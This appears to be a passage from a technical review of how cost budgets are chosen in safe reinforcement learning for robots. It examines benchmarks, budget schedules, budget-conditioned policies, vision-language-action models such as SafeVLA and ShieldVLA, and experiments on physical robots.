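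*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, calls finding that set the main challenge of the approach. A learned estimate of the set can be wrong. The classical theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume a deterministic policy. With random outcomes, often no state is perfectly safe, so *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no answer with an estimate between 0 and 1.

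Barrier functions also keep a robot inside a set of safe states by correcting its actions as little as possible when it gets close to leaving. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) learn such a function from recorded data because they consider limits on expected cost too weak when even one violation is unacceptable. Their guarantee covers one step at a time and assumes no learning errors.

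Even with a zero budget, the designer still has to choose numbers, such as the range of 0.5 to 1.5 in which the quadrotor should stay. But these limits apply at each step and are in physical units, so an engineer can compare them with the height of a ceiling, which isn't possible with a budget of 25.

### Zero or a small positive number?

A budget of zero suits harm that cannot be undone. A robot arm that breaks someone's hand in one shift out of a hundred can have a low average cost, but that does not help the injured person. The Swimmer results add a practical reason, since algorithms tend to use whatever budget they are given, even on tasks they could do without it. But a delivery robot that briefly exceeds its preferred motor temperature has not seriously failed, so Zhang, So and colleagues overstate the case when they write that real robotic applications always require zero violation.

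A small positive budget makes more sense when the cost signal is unreliable. If a contact sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 steps, a robot that never touches anything will still average a cost of 0.1 per 1,000-step episode. With a budget of zero, the penalty would keep rising because of false alarms that the robot can't prevent by changing its behaviour. A budget slightly above 0.1 would allow for them.

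Exploration is another reason to set the budget above zero. A robot that has not yet learned to steer will hit things, and if reducing cost always comes first, the easiest thing for it to learn is to avoid the task, as happened with CPO. This argument supports tolerating some collisions during training, perhaps in simulation, but it doesn't justify accepting the same number afterwards.

Testing also cannot confirm a violation rate of zero. After 300 episodes without a violation, an experimenter can be 95 per cent confident only that violations occur in fewer than about 1 per cent of episodes. A developer can therefore use tests to support a promised rate below 1 per cent, but a promise of zero requires a proof about the robot and its surroundings.

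Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that an episode contains any violation to a chosen level δ. This limit is easier to interpret than an average of 25 unsafe steps, and it is less strict than a budget of zero. They prove that, with high probability, training exceeds δ by no more than a margin that depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. Designers can remove this excess by setting the training limit below δ by the size of the margin, provided δ is larger than the margin.

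Shrinking the margin can take many episodes. One of the proof's two conditions on sample size requires about 88,000 episodes per update to keep the sampling error to one percentage point, with at most a 5 per cent chance of failure at each update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid and a drone did not meet all the theory's assumptions.

A designer can give each cost its own budget, so the same robot can have a budget of zero for hitting people and a positive one for motor wear.

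## Do results survive a different budget, and can the choice wait?

Most of the results so far come from one budget per task, and nobody can justify the number used. Experiments that vary the budget suggest that it often affects the conclusions. Some researchers have built methods that change the budget during training or leave the choice until deployment.

### What a tighter budget costs

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the CRAX tasks with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each budget, and its reward fell on every task as the budget got tighter. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

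Some asymmetry is to be expected. Let $R(d)$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn within a budget *d*. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each episode and follows either the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best policy for 35. Its average cost is at most 25, and its reward is the average of $R(15)$ and $R(35)$. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well, so

$$R(25)\ge\tfrac12\bigl(R(15)+R(35)\bigr),\quad\text{and therefore}\quad R(25)-R(15)\ge R(35)-R(25).$$

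Training doesn't always find the best policy, so the experiment could have come out differently. The experiment also shows that the difference is large, at least for PPO-Lagrangian. Part of the difference may come from budgets that don't bind. On the easiest level of Height, for example, unconstrained PPO has a cost of about 20, so lowering the budget from 25 to 15 imposes a restriction, but raising it to 35 doesn't remove one.

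In theory, the slope of $R(d)$ is the Lagrange multiplier λ. Once training has settled, λ is roughly the reward gained from one more unit of budget. If papers reported the final λ with the budget, readers could judge how much a small change in the budget would affect the reward.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of budgets on simulated robot hands that play the piano. In this experiment, cost grows as the motors' total power rises further above a reference level. The default budget for such costs is 2 per cent of the number of steps, or 14.4 for a piece of 720 steps. The paper gives no reason for the 2 per cent, but the rule keeps the permitted cost per step the same for short and long pieces, which a fixed budget of 25 would not.

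Two algorithms, CPO and CUP (conservative update policy), were trained to play one piece with four hands under budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Playing was scored with F1, which falls when the hands press wrong keys or miss required ones. CPO had lower reward and F1 at the two stricter budgets than at the two looser ones. CUP did not improve steadily as the budget grew, and its final F1 was lowest at 144, the loosest budget.

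A looser budget can't reduce the best attainable reward, because any policy that stays within 43.2 also stays within 144. CUP's poor result at 144 must therefore come from imperfect training, from chance, or from the difference between F1 and the reward that CUP maximises. Chance is a serious possibility, since each setting had only three random seeds. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval at three seeds was about ±40 per cent of the mean.

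Neither algorithm got its average cost down to 4.32 in the 5 million training steps, so their rewards at that setting don't show how well the hands could play within the budget.

The effect of a budget also depends on what it restricts. When Xu and colleagues limited the range of the finger joints, CPO reduced cost without losing reward compared with unconstrained PPO. When they limited power, the constrained methods played worse. The hands can presumably reach the right keys within the permitted joint range, but they need power to play quickly.

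### Can a new budget change which method wins?

The CRAX experiment can't show whether the same algorithm is better at every budget, because it varied the budget for only one algorithm. The piano experiment varied it for two, but Xu and colleagues analysed each separately and did not report which was better at each budget.

Changing the budget sometimes changes which algorithm does better. In the SB-TRPO experiments on the Point robot's goal task, C-TRPO earned less safe reward than RCPO and CPO with a budget of zero but more than either with a budget of 15, although its lead over RCPO was small. When Li, Ruan and Geng switched to a uniform budget of 20, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-BT also reversed their order by return on both the push and button tasks, though the margins were mostly narrow.

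The published CRAX results for one method, PPOCost, can also be scored against a different budget. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate and never uses the budget, so its policies would be the same under any budget. At a budget of 25, it is safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks, the same number as PPO-Lagrangian. At 15, it would be safe on only four or five, depending on how its cost of 15.0 on Height was rounded. PPO-Lagrangian adapts to the budget during training, so at 15 it would probably have been safe on more tasks than PPOCost.

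Rankings can also change while the budget stays the same. On the Point's push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. It had earned about half as much reward as FOCOPS before the change and earned more than FOCOPS after it. A ranking from one budget and one set of training parameters is therefore weak evidence about which method is better in general.

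### Scoring each method at several budgets

In offline safe reinforcement learning, a policy learns entirely from recorded episodes. Researchers commonly test each method at several budgets. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for its benchmark, DSRL, which has 38 tasks from three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | Maximum steps per episode | Budgets |
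|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

Liu and colleagues use more than one budget because they consider a method more versatile if it copes with both low and high ones. A low budget is hard to learn because the recordings contain few safe episodes and many risky ones with high rewards. With a high budget, the proportions are reversed. They don't use more budgets because all but one of their methods need retraining for each, and a full sweep would mean training thousands of policies. They give no reason for the particular values, each of which is double the one before.

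For each task, they train every method with three seeds at each budget and run each policy for 20 episodes. They then average the normalised cost across all three budgets and count a method as safe if this average is below 1.

That average can hide violations. Suppose a method has a cost of 30 under a budget of 20, 36 under a budget of 40, and 40 under a budget of 80. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.97, so it counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest budget by half. A method that ignores the budget and always has a cost of *C* gets

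$$\frac13\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)\approx\frac{C}{34.3},$$

so it passes with any cost up to 34.

This probably happened on the easier of the Point's goal tasks. One baseline there, which imitates all the recordings, both safe and unsafe, scored 0.95. Its training doesn't involve the budget, so its cost was presumably about 33 in every case, which is within the budgets of 40 and 80 but well above the budget of 20.

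Some of the budgets may also restrict very little. In the recordings for CarRun, a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, the highest cost of any episode is 40, so a budget of 40 excludes none of them. Liu and colleagues also tuned the methods' safety settings at a budget of 40, which is the middle value for Safety-Gymnasium but the highest for the other two simulators. Methods that need different settings for strict budgets may have been at a disadvantage.

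Testing at three budgets is still better than testing at one, because a method can't succeed as easily by suiting one particular budget. But two methods could rank differently at budgets of 20 and 80, and the average would not show it. Reporting results separately for each budget would show it and require no extra training.

### Starting loose and tightening later

An experimenter can also change the budget during training. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, start with a budget of η times *d*, where η is greater than 1, and lower it in a straight line to *d*. In epoch *e*, the budget is

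$$d'=\left(\eta-(\eta-1)\,\frac{\min(e,\,e_{\max})}{e_{\max}}\right)d ,$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the epoch in which the budget reaches its final value. Their experiments use η = 2, $e_{\max}$ = 50 and *d* = 25, which gives:

| Epoch | Budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 25 | 37.5 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 50 and later | 25 |

Each epoch has 30,000 steps, so the budget reaches 25 after 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps.

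Zhang and Guo give two reasons for the loose start. Their method predicts how much cost the rest of the episode will bring, and these predictions are poor at first, so a strict budget could penalise safe behaviour. They also want the robot to explore and learn the task before it concentrates on safety, because otherwise it may settle into a safe region and never learn anything useful.

The first reason is especially important for their method because its penalty is so steep. The method multiplies the reward at each step by a weight of about $1-3^{\,C-d'}$, where *C* is the cost so far plus the predicted future cost and *d'* is the budget. If *C* is 30, the weight is almost exactly 1 under the initial budget of 50, so the robot keeps almost all of its reward. Under a budget of 25, the weight is −242. An error of a few units in an early prediction could therefore outweigh everything else the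 robot learns from that step.

They tested the schedule by removing it on two of the Point's goal tasks, with three runs each. On the easier task, the robot with a fixed budget earned much less reward early in training. On the harder task, its reward was significantly lower and varied more between runs. This supports starting with a loose budget on difficult tasks, but it doesn't show whether 2 is a good value for η, because they report no other values.

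With episodes of 1,000 steps, the schedule also allows about 19,000 more unsafe steps over the first 50 training epochs than a fixed budget of 25 would. These steps do no harm in a simulator, but they could cause serious harm on a physical robot.

The final budget is as arbitrary as before. Zhang and Guo describe their settings, including the budget of 25, as consistent with a recommendation by Ray and colleagues, who used 25 but gave no reason for it. With the schedule, the experimenter must also choose two more numbers, η and $e_{\max}$.

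### Policies that take the budget as an input

Users can choose the budget at deployment if the policy receives it as an input, along with its sensor readings. They can then change it without retraining.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) lets the user choose the budget at deployment. It uses a sequence model, the kind of network used for text, which learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the recent steps and from the reward and cost still to come. The user enters the total reward and cost they want, and the model produces actions that would typically lead to those totals. CDT is the only method in the DSRL comparison that needs no retraining for a new budget. CAPS (constraint-adaptive policy switching) instead learns several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost, and switches between them during the episode according to the budget.

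Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend reachability methods from avoiding all violations to staying within a budget. Their method, BCRL, identifies the actions after which the robot can still keep its future cost within the remaining budget. It works in three steps:

1. Ignoring reward, estimate from the recordings $Q(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*.
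2. Pair each recorded step with a random budget that is at least $Q(s,a)$, so that the recorded action is permitted under that budget.
3. Train a policy to maximise reward on this enlarged data set, with the budget as an extra input.

The method needs no Lagrange multiplier because the estimate of the lowest possible cost doesn't depend on the policy that maximizes reward. The second step covers a wide range of budgets, so a single policy learns to act under all of them.

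The remaining budget has to change as the episode goes on. Subtracting each cost from it works when an action always has the same result, but can fail when results are random. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 and costs are not discounted. It takes an action that has zero cost and is equally likely to lead to a clear route, where the lowest possible future cost is 0, or a blocked one, where it is 12. The action is permitted because the expected cost is 6. But if the route is blocked, the robot still has a budget of 10 and faces a future cost of at least 12, so no action is permitted.

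BCRL therefore carries forward the slack, the difference between the budget δ and the lowest expected cost:

$$\delta' = V(s')+\frac{\delta-Q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $V(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the next state, and γ is the discount factor. In the example, the slack is 4, so the new budget is 4 on the clear route and 16 on the blocked one, which average 10. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that takes only permitted actions meets the original budget on average, provided the budget is attainable and the cost estimates are exact. The guarantee doesn't cover individual episodes, because a robot that happens to face higher costs gets a larger budget. Sauté RL, by contrast, aims to keep the total cost of every episode within the same budget.

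BCRL was compared with CDT and CAPS on the DSRL tasks, and the results were averaged over three budgets, as is usual. Rewards are scaled using the lowest and highest rewards recorded for each task.

| Simulator | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | CAPS: reward | CAPS: cost | BCRL: reward | BCRL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
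| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

BCRL's normalised cost stayed below 1 on all 28 tasks in the main table, whereas CAPS exceeded 1 on three and CDT on twelve. BCRL also earned much more reward than the others on the driving tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, however, CDT earned considerably more reward than BCRL while exceeding the budget by only 6 per cent on average, so someone who could tolerate that overshoot might prefer CDT.

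These averages are a poor test of whether the policies respond to the budget, which is the main reason to use such policies. A policy that ignored its budget and always had a cost of 20 would score 0.58 on Safety-Gymnasium, almost the same as BCRL, though nothing suggests that BCRL behaves this way. Brahmanage and Kumar show costs separately for two budgets in a small grid world where they could calculate the best possible policy, and BCRL met both budgets with only a small loss of reward. The same breakdown by budget is needed for the robot tasks.

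They also trained policies on records of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. BCRL completed 88 per cent of its voyages and CAPS 73 per cent, but BCRL came into close quarters with other ships slightly more often, at a rate of 0.26 against 0.23. The recorded ships' rate was 0.30. A rate taken from records like these could be a starting point for a budget because it describes what crews already do in those waters, although common practice isn't necessarily safe.

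### Who chooses, and with what information?

Choosing the budget at deployment has practical advantages. The operator of a warehouse robot could enter a low budget while people are on the floor and a higher one at night. Someone who knows the site could set the budget even if they can't train a policy. But a manager whose robot is behind schedule could also raise it in a few seconds.

BCRL's cost estimates indicate the lowest budget that any policy could meet, which would save an operator from entering an unattainable number. An operator could also run the policy in simulation at several budgets and compare the rewards. This would show how much performance is lost by tightening the budget, but not how much harm is acceptable.

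Methods like these change who picks the budget and when, but they don't give that person a reason to pick one value over another. That person may also know less than the researchers did about what the budget means. In the MetaDrive tasks, for example, cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. An operator who raises the budget from 20 to 40 can't tell from the number which of these the vehicle will do more often.

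## How are budgets set for vision-language-action models?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" into actions. It first learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, so it already has some skill when reinforcement learning begins. As is usual for fine-tuning under a cost constraint, the model then attempts tasks in a simulator, and an algorithm such as PPO updates it, using a Lagrange multiplier to weigh cost against reward.

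### A fifth of what FLaRe did

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to SPOC, a model that controls a simulated mobile robot with an arm. In computer-generated houses, the robot has up to 600 steps to find an object (the ObjNav task), pick one up (PickUp) or do both (Fetch).

SafeVLA defines five kinds of unsafe event, each with a cost of 1. The table shows the average cost per episode for SPOC, for the SafeVLA policy and for FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same model for task success alone.

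| Category | What costs 1 | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding in a confined space | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | Hitting something seen earlier but now out of view | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing items in a dense cluster | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | Dislodging an unstable object | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching, for example, a lit stove | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

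Some of these categories have their own limits. For instance, an object counts as unstable if a push of about 0.2 newtons moves it further than a set distance. That distance is part of the cost function, like a per-step speed limit. The published pseudocode gives it only as a symbol.

The formal problem has a separate budget for each of the five cost categories, but the training rule adds the costs and compares the total with a single budget. A bump in a corner therefore counts the same as contact with a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues used equal costs because severity depends on context. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home.

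Corner and blind-spot collisions make up 96 per cent of FLaRe's cost, so a policy can meet a budget on total cost with little improvement in the other three categories. The large reductions that Zhang and colleagues report in every category hold relative to SPOC, but their policy had more contact with dangerous equipment than FLaRe, at 0.065 against 0.020. If these averages come from 200 test episodes, as the figures suggest, the totals were 13 and 4. These are too few to show a real increase, but a budget on total cost would not prevent one.

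In *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues set the budget to 20 per cent of the cost that FLaRe reached after training. They call this a common practice that "avoids arbitrary absolute values" and cite the FOCOPS paper and Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers still have to choose the fraction, though, and neither source uses 20 per cent. The main FOCOPS experiments used 50 per cent. Safety-Gymnasium sets its per-step speed limit at half of a baseline's top speed, but its cost budget is a fixed 25.

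The evidence for 20 per cent comes from a test on ObjNav, where FLaRe's cost after training was 11.5982. Zhang and colleagues tried budgets of 10, 20 and 50 per cent of that figure (about 1.16, 2.32 and 5.80). Stricter budgets lowered costs, but the researchers warn that 10 per cent might slightly reduce the success rate, and they conclude that 20 per cent "offers a balance". This reason is based on task performance and does not depend on how much harm a unit of cost represents. They report no such test for PickUp or Fetch.

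### Where the SafeVLA policies ended up

The next table compares the budgets with the final costs in houses that the robot had not seen in training. The paper gives FLaRe's cost after training for ObjNav, but not for PickUp or Fetch in the main text or Appendices A–H, so the budgets for those two tasks are estimates based on FLaRe's test results.

| Task | FLaRe's cost | Budget (20%) | SafeVLA's final cost | Share of budget used |
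|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjNav | 11.60 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 80% |
| PickUp | 7.08 | about 1.42 | 0.37 | about 26% |
| Fetch | 43.36 | about 8.67 | 8.08 or 8.98 | about 93% or 104% |

The policy's cost was fairly close to its budget on ObjNav and far below it on PickUp. On Fetch, it is unclear whether the policy met its budget, because the paper reports a cost of 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another, and the estimated budget lies between the two.

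The paper's headline result is that SafeVLA reduced cost by 83.58 per cent compared with FLaRe. Total cost across the three tasks fell from 62.8 to 10.3, and two thirds of that fall comes from Fetch. The budget largely determined this figure, because a method that meets a budget of 20 per cent of FLaRe's cost has to reduce that cost by at least 80 per cent. The result therefore shows that the constraint worked. With a budget of 50 per cent, an equally good algorithm could have reported a reduction of little more than half.

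The percentage also doesn't show that the remaining cost is acceptable. On Fetch, the robot still incurred eight or nine units of cost per attempt. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested SafeVLA themselves and counted an episode as a success only if it contained no violation. On this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59 per cent of ObjNav episodes and 34 per cent of Fetch episodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported ordinary success rates of 86.5 and 63.7 per cent. In many episodes, the robot evidently hit something before reaching its goal.

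Whether the model stayed within its budget also depended on its surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the test houses, the cost on ObjNav rose to between 2.49 and 3.21, above the budget of 2.32. On Fetch, new colours alone raised the cost to 15.3. When they trained the model in simplified one-room scenes, its cost on ObjNav was 5.01. A budget limits the average cost in the scenes used for training, so an operator who moves the robot to a different building can't assume that it will stay within the budget there.

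### A budget on predicted contact

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA inside a learned video model, so exploration can't damage anything. The VLA proposes eight actions at a time, and the video model generates the frames that would follow. A small safety network estimates the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle at each of the eight steps. This network was trained on simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions.

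The formal problem in *SafeDojo* has a budget on the discounted total cost, but training uses a different quantity. It takes the 16 highest contact probabilities in an imagined episode, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(16)}$, and requires their mean to be at most 0.2 on average:

$$c=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_{(j)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d=0.2 .$$

This keeps a long safe stretch from diluting a short dangerous one. It also means that the budget of 0.2 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of unsafe steps. An episode with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, and is within the budget. A 240-step episode with a contact probability of 0.2 at every step is also within the budget, although its expected number of contact steps is 48.

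Neither the main text nor Appendices A–I explains the choice of a budget of 0.2 or reports results for any other budget. The paper does test different starting values for the multiplier on one task. The rate of safe success, meaning the robot completes the task without touching the obstacle, was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2, 48 per cent with 0.3 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

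The multiplier's starting value matters because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates and the multiplier changes slowly. Tightening the budget from 0.2 to 0.1 would directly add 0.005 to the multiplier at each update, or 0.1 over 20 updates. Starting the multiplier at 0.3 instead of 0.2 adds the same 0.1 from the beginning. In a short run, the starting value may therefore influence the policy at least as much as the budget does.

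The selected policy finished with a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment. The simulator results, apparently for the same task, support that caution. The robot touched the obstacle in 28 per cent of episodes and spent an average of 8.7 steps per episode in contact. If each of those collisions had lasted at least 16 steps, accurate predictions would have given a cost of 0.28, which is over the budget. Some were probably shorter, so the results don't prove that the predictions were too low.

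*SafeDojo* reports that its method succeeded safely in 53 per cent of episodes across 16 tasks, against 45 per cent for SafeVLA. Most of the gain came from completing more tasks. The paper's per-task results average to 73 per cent of episodes without collisions for SafeDojo and 71 per cent for SafeVLA. With obstacles in positions that neither method had trained on, the two were almost equal on safe success, and SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often (76 against 74 per cent). The paper doesn't report SafeVLA's cost budget, and a looser or tighter one might have changed the comparison.

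### The default of 25, with a vision-language model added

A vision-language model can also affect safety training without controlling the robot. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming trained small driving policies that act on numerical sensor readings, so the policies are not VLAs. An image-and-text model called CLIP compared rendered views with descriptions such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Scores for safe-sounding descriptions added a bonus to the reward. Scores for dangerous-sounding ones entered the multiplier's update, which used

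$$(J_c-d)+0.01\,(\bar{s}-0.5)$$

instead of $J_c-d$ alone, where $\bar{s}$ is the average danger score.

The extra term is equivalent to a small change in the budget. The multiplier settles when the whole expression is zero, so the target cost becomes $d-0.01(\bar{s}-0.5)$. In the racing experiments, the average score was 0.624, which lowered a budget of 25 by about 0.001. Tetteh and Fleming confirmed from training records that the term had almost no effect on the multiplier.

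The main experiments all used a budget of 25 and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. Sections 1–9 and Appendices A–C of the paper give no reason for either number. The 25 probably came from OmniSafe, the training software, whose own benchmark uses the same budget. Because the catastrophe threshold is a multiple of the budget, a higher budget would have raised it too. With a budget of 50, an episode with 150 unsafe steps would no longer have counted as a catastrophe.

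With the reward bonus, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest of three driving settings but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. On the hardest track of a separate racing task, one version of the method had a mean test cost of 22, just within the budget, but 6.4 per cent of its episodes were catastrophic.

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the budget on that track, using a version without the extra multiplier term. With budgets of 15, 25 and 35, the average cost over the last ten rounds of training was 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5. The cost exceeded the budget in every setting, and was only about 9% higher with a budget of 35 than with a budget of 15. The budgets of 15 and 35 had only one run each. The track is also poorly suited to studying budgets, because none of the policies tested for progress completed the first of its seven stages, and a lower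 cost often meant only that the car had moved less.

### Does ShieldVLA do without a budget?

Tayal and Nambi object to budgets on expected cost because a limit on the average allows occasional critical violations, and a penalty that applies everywhere makes the robot overly cautious even when it is in no danger. They replace the penalty with a safety critic based on reachability, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid every future violation.

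The critic needs a safety margin ℓ for each camera view *o*, positive when the view is safe and negative when it is not. For each action *a*, it learns

$$Q(o,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(o)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\ell(o),\;\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $o'$ is the next view and γ is the discount factor. (If the next view is uncertain, the formula uses an expected value.) Suppose the margin is now 0.5, but even the safest continuation has a value of −0.2. With γ at 0.99, *Q* is −0.19, so the critic marks the action as unsafe before anything has gone wrong.

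The VLA then learns only from the task reward on training data where *Q* is above a threshold δ, and learns only to raise *Q* on the rest.

The margins come from another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores each view on several questions. For the navigation robot, these cover how close the nearest obstacle is (weighted 5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), whether they are touching (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2) and how much room there is to manoeuvre (3). Tayal and Nambi set these weights by hand, then calibrated the total using one label per episode, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened.

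On ObjNav, these scores separated views in safe episodes from views in unsafe ones only slightly better than chance (0.548, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test is harsh, though, because most views in an unsafe episode may show nothing wrong.

The method still has a budget on expected cost, the kind of limit that Tayal and Nambi criticise. In the regions that the critic marks as unsafe, a coefficient β controls how strongly training favours safety. β rises when the average episode cost exceeds the budget, $c_{\max}$, and falls otherwise. This budget has less influence than SafeVLA's because β never drops below 0.5 and has no effect outside those regions.

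| Task | Budget $c_{\max}$ | Threshold δ | SafeVLA's cost | ShieldVLA's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 3.0 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| ObjNav | 2.32 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch | 8.67 | 0.05 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 2.0 | 0.08 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA gives no reason for any of its five budgets in the main text or Appendices A–G. The budgets for ObjNav and Fetch are exactly 20 per cent of FLaRe's costs, so they almost certainly follow SafeVLA's rule. These budgets therefore also depend on how often FLaRe collided with furniture. The paper reports no other values of $c_{\max}$, perhaps because one training run on Fetch takes about 700 GPU-hours.

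ShieldVLA's final cost was below budget on three tasks and above it on two. On TurtleBot-Nav, test episodes could last 400 steps and training episodes only 100, which may explain why the cost exceeded the budget. On Franka-Reach, the contact sensor was used only for evaluation, so the training cost presumably came from the vision-language model's scores. If so, the budget of 2.0 and the final cost of 3.50 may be in different units.

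Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA. The costs in the paper's results table give an average reduction of 47 per cent, or 55 per cent if the costs are added up first. Assuming a cost of zero on Dubins-VL reproduces the reported figure. The paper's text gives the cost there as zero, but the results table and a check with three training runs both give 1.30. Despite this error, ShieldVLA had the lower cost on all five tasks. Like SafeVLA's 83.58 per cent, the reduction is relative to another method, so it doesn't show whether 5.5 units of cost per attempt at Fetch is tolerable.

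A further experiment supports the second of their two objections better than the first. On TurtleBot-Nav, they kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation fell from 54 to 33 per cent, while the average cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80. The threshold therefore seems to help mainly by letting the robot pursue its task when it is safe. Replacing the vision-language scores with a plain collision signal reduced the average cost on that task to 2.80, but success without a violation fell to 31 per cent.

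The choice of δ can greatly affect the cost. In theory the boundary between safe and unsafe is at zero, and a positive δ allows for errors in the critic. On Dubins-VL, raising δ from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and left the success rate almost unchanged, going from 42 to 41 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the main result for the same task, a cost of 1.30 with δ at 0.2. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that where unsafe events are very rare, δ becomes "effectively a hand-tuned hyperparameter", and they expect to have to retune it on a physical robot.

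Unlike $c_{\max}$, δ can be roughly interpreted as a probability. The calibration gives safe and unsafe examples equal weight and defines a margin of zero as even odds that a view comes from an unsafe episode. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a 45 per cent probability that the episode is unsafe, and a margin of 0.05 to 49 per cent. These are not probabilities of harm, because the label covers the whole episode and unsafe episodes may be much rarer in use than in the calibration. Even so, a training rule that treats a view as safe at nearly even odds is lenient, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it is strict enough.

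## Do experiments on physical robots take budgets from the hardware?

Almost all the experiments so far ran in simulators, where no robot can break. A physical robot has motors with a maximum torque and speed, and joints that stop at certain angles. Researchers who train policies for real robots often base the per-step limit, above which a step counts as unsafe, on these values. They rarely use them to set the budget, which is the amount of violation they permit. They mostly choose the budget so that the robot can learn.

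Four papers describe both choices in some detail for policies that ran on real robots. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) taught a Sawyer arm to reach for targets while keeping a cube in its gripper visible to a camera. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk without falling. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies in simulation for seven robots and ran them on two real ones, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) also trained in simulation, then had the four-legged Solo-12 cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot.

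| Work and robot | Per-step limit | Stated source of the limit | Permitted violation | Stated source of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues, Sawyer | Cube visible to the camera | The task | 5% of steps | None |
| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur | Pitch 15°, roll 30° | Purpose given (preventing falls), but not the source of the angles | Average margin of at least zero | None |
| Kim and colleagues, Raibo | Ranges for joint angle, speed and torque | Motor specifications, the robot's description file or judgement | 2.5%, averaged over the joints | "a fairly small value" |
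| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | Torque 3 Nm, joint speed 16 rad/s, foot force 50 N | For torque, what the actuators should avoid | No fixed rate | Penalty strength chosen to help learning |

### Learning on the machine itself

Bohez and colleagues trained a real Sawyer arm with obstacles in front of the camera. The camera had to see at least one of the cube's markers in 95 per cent of steps, so the arm could hide the cube for 30 steps in a full episode of 600. No hardware figure could have determined this limit, because losing sight of the cube does not harm the arm. They also constrained a Minitaur to a minimum walking speed, but only in simulation.

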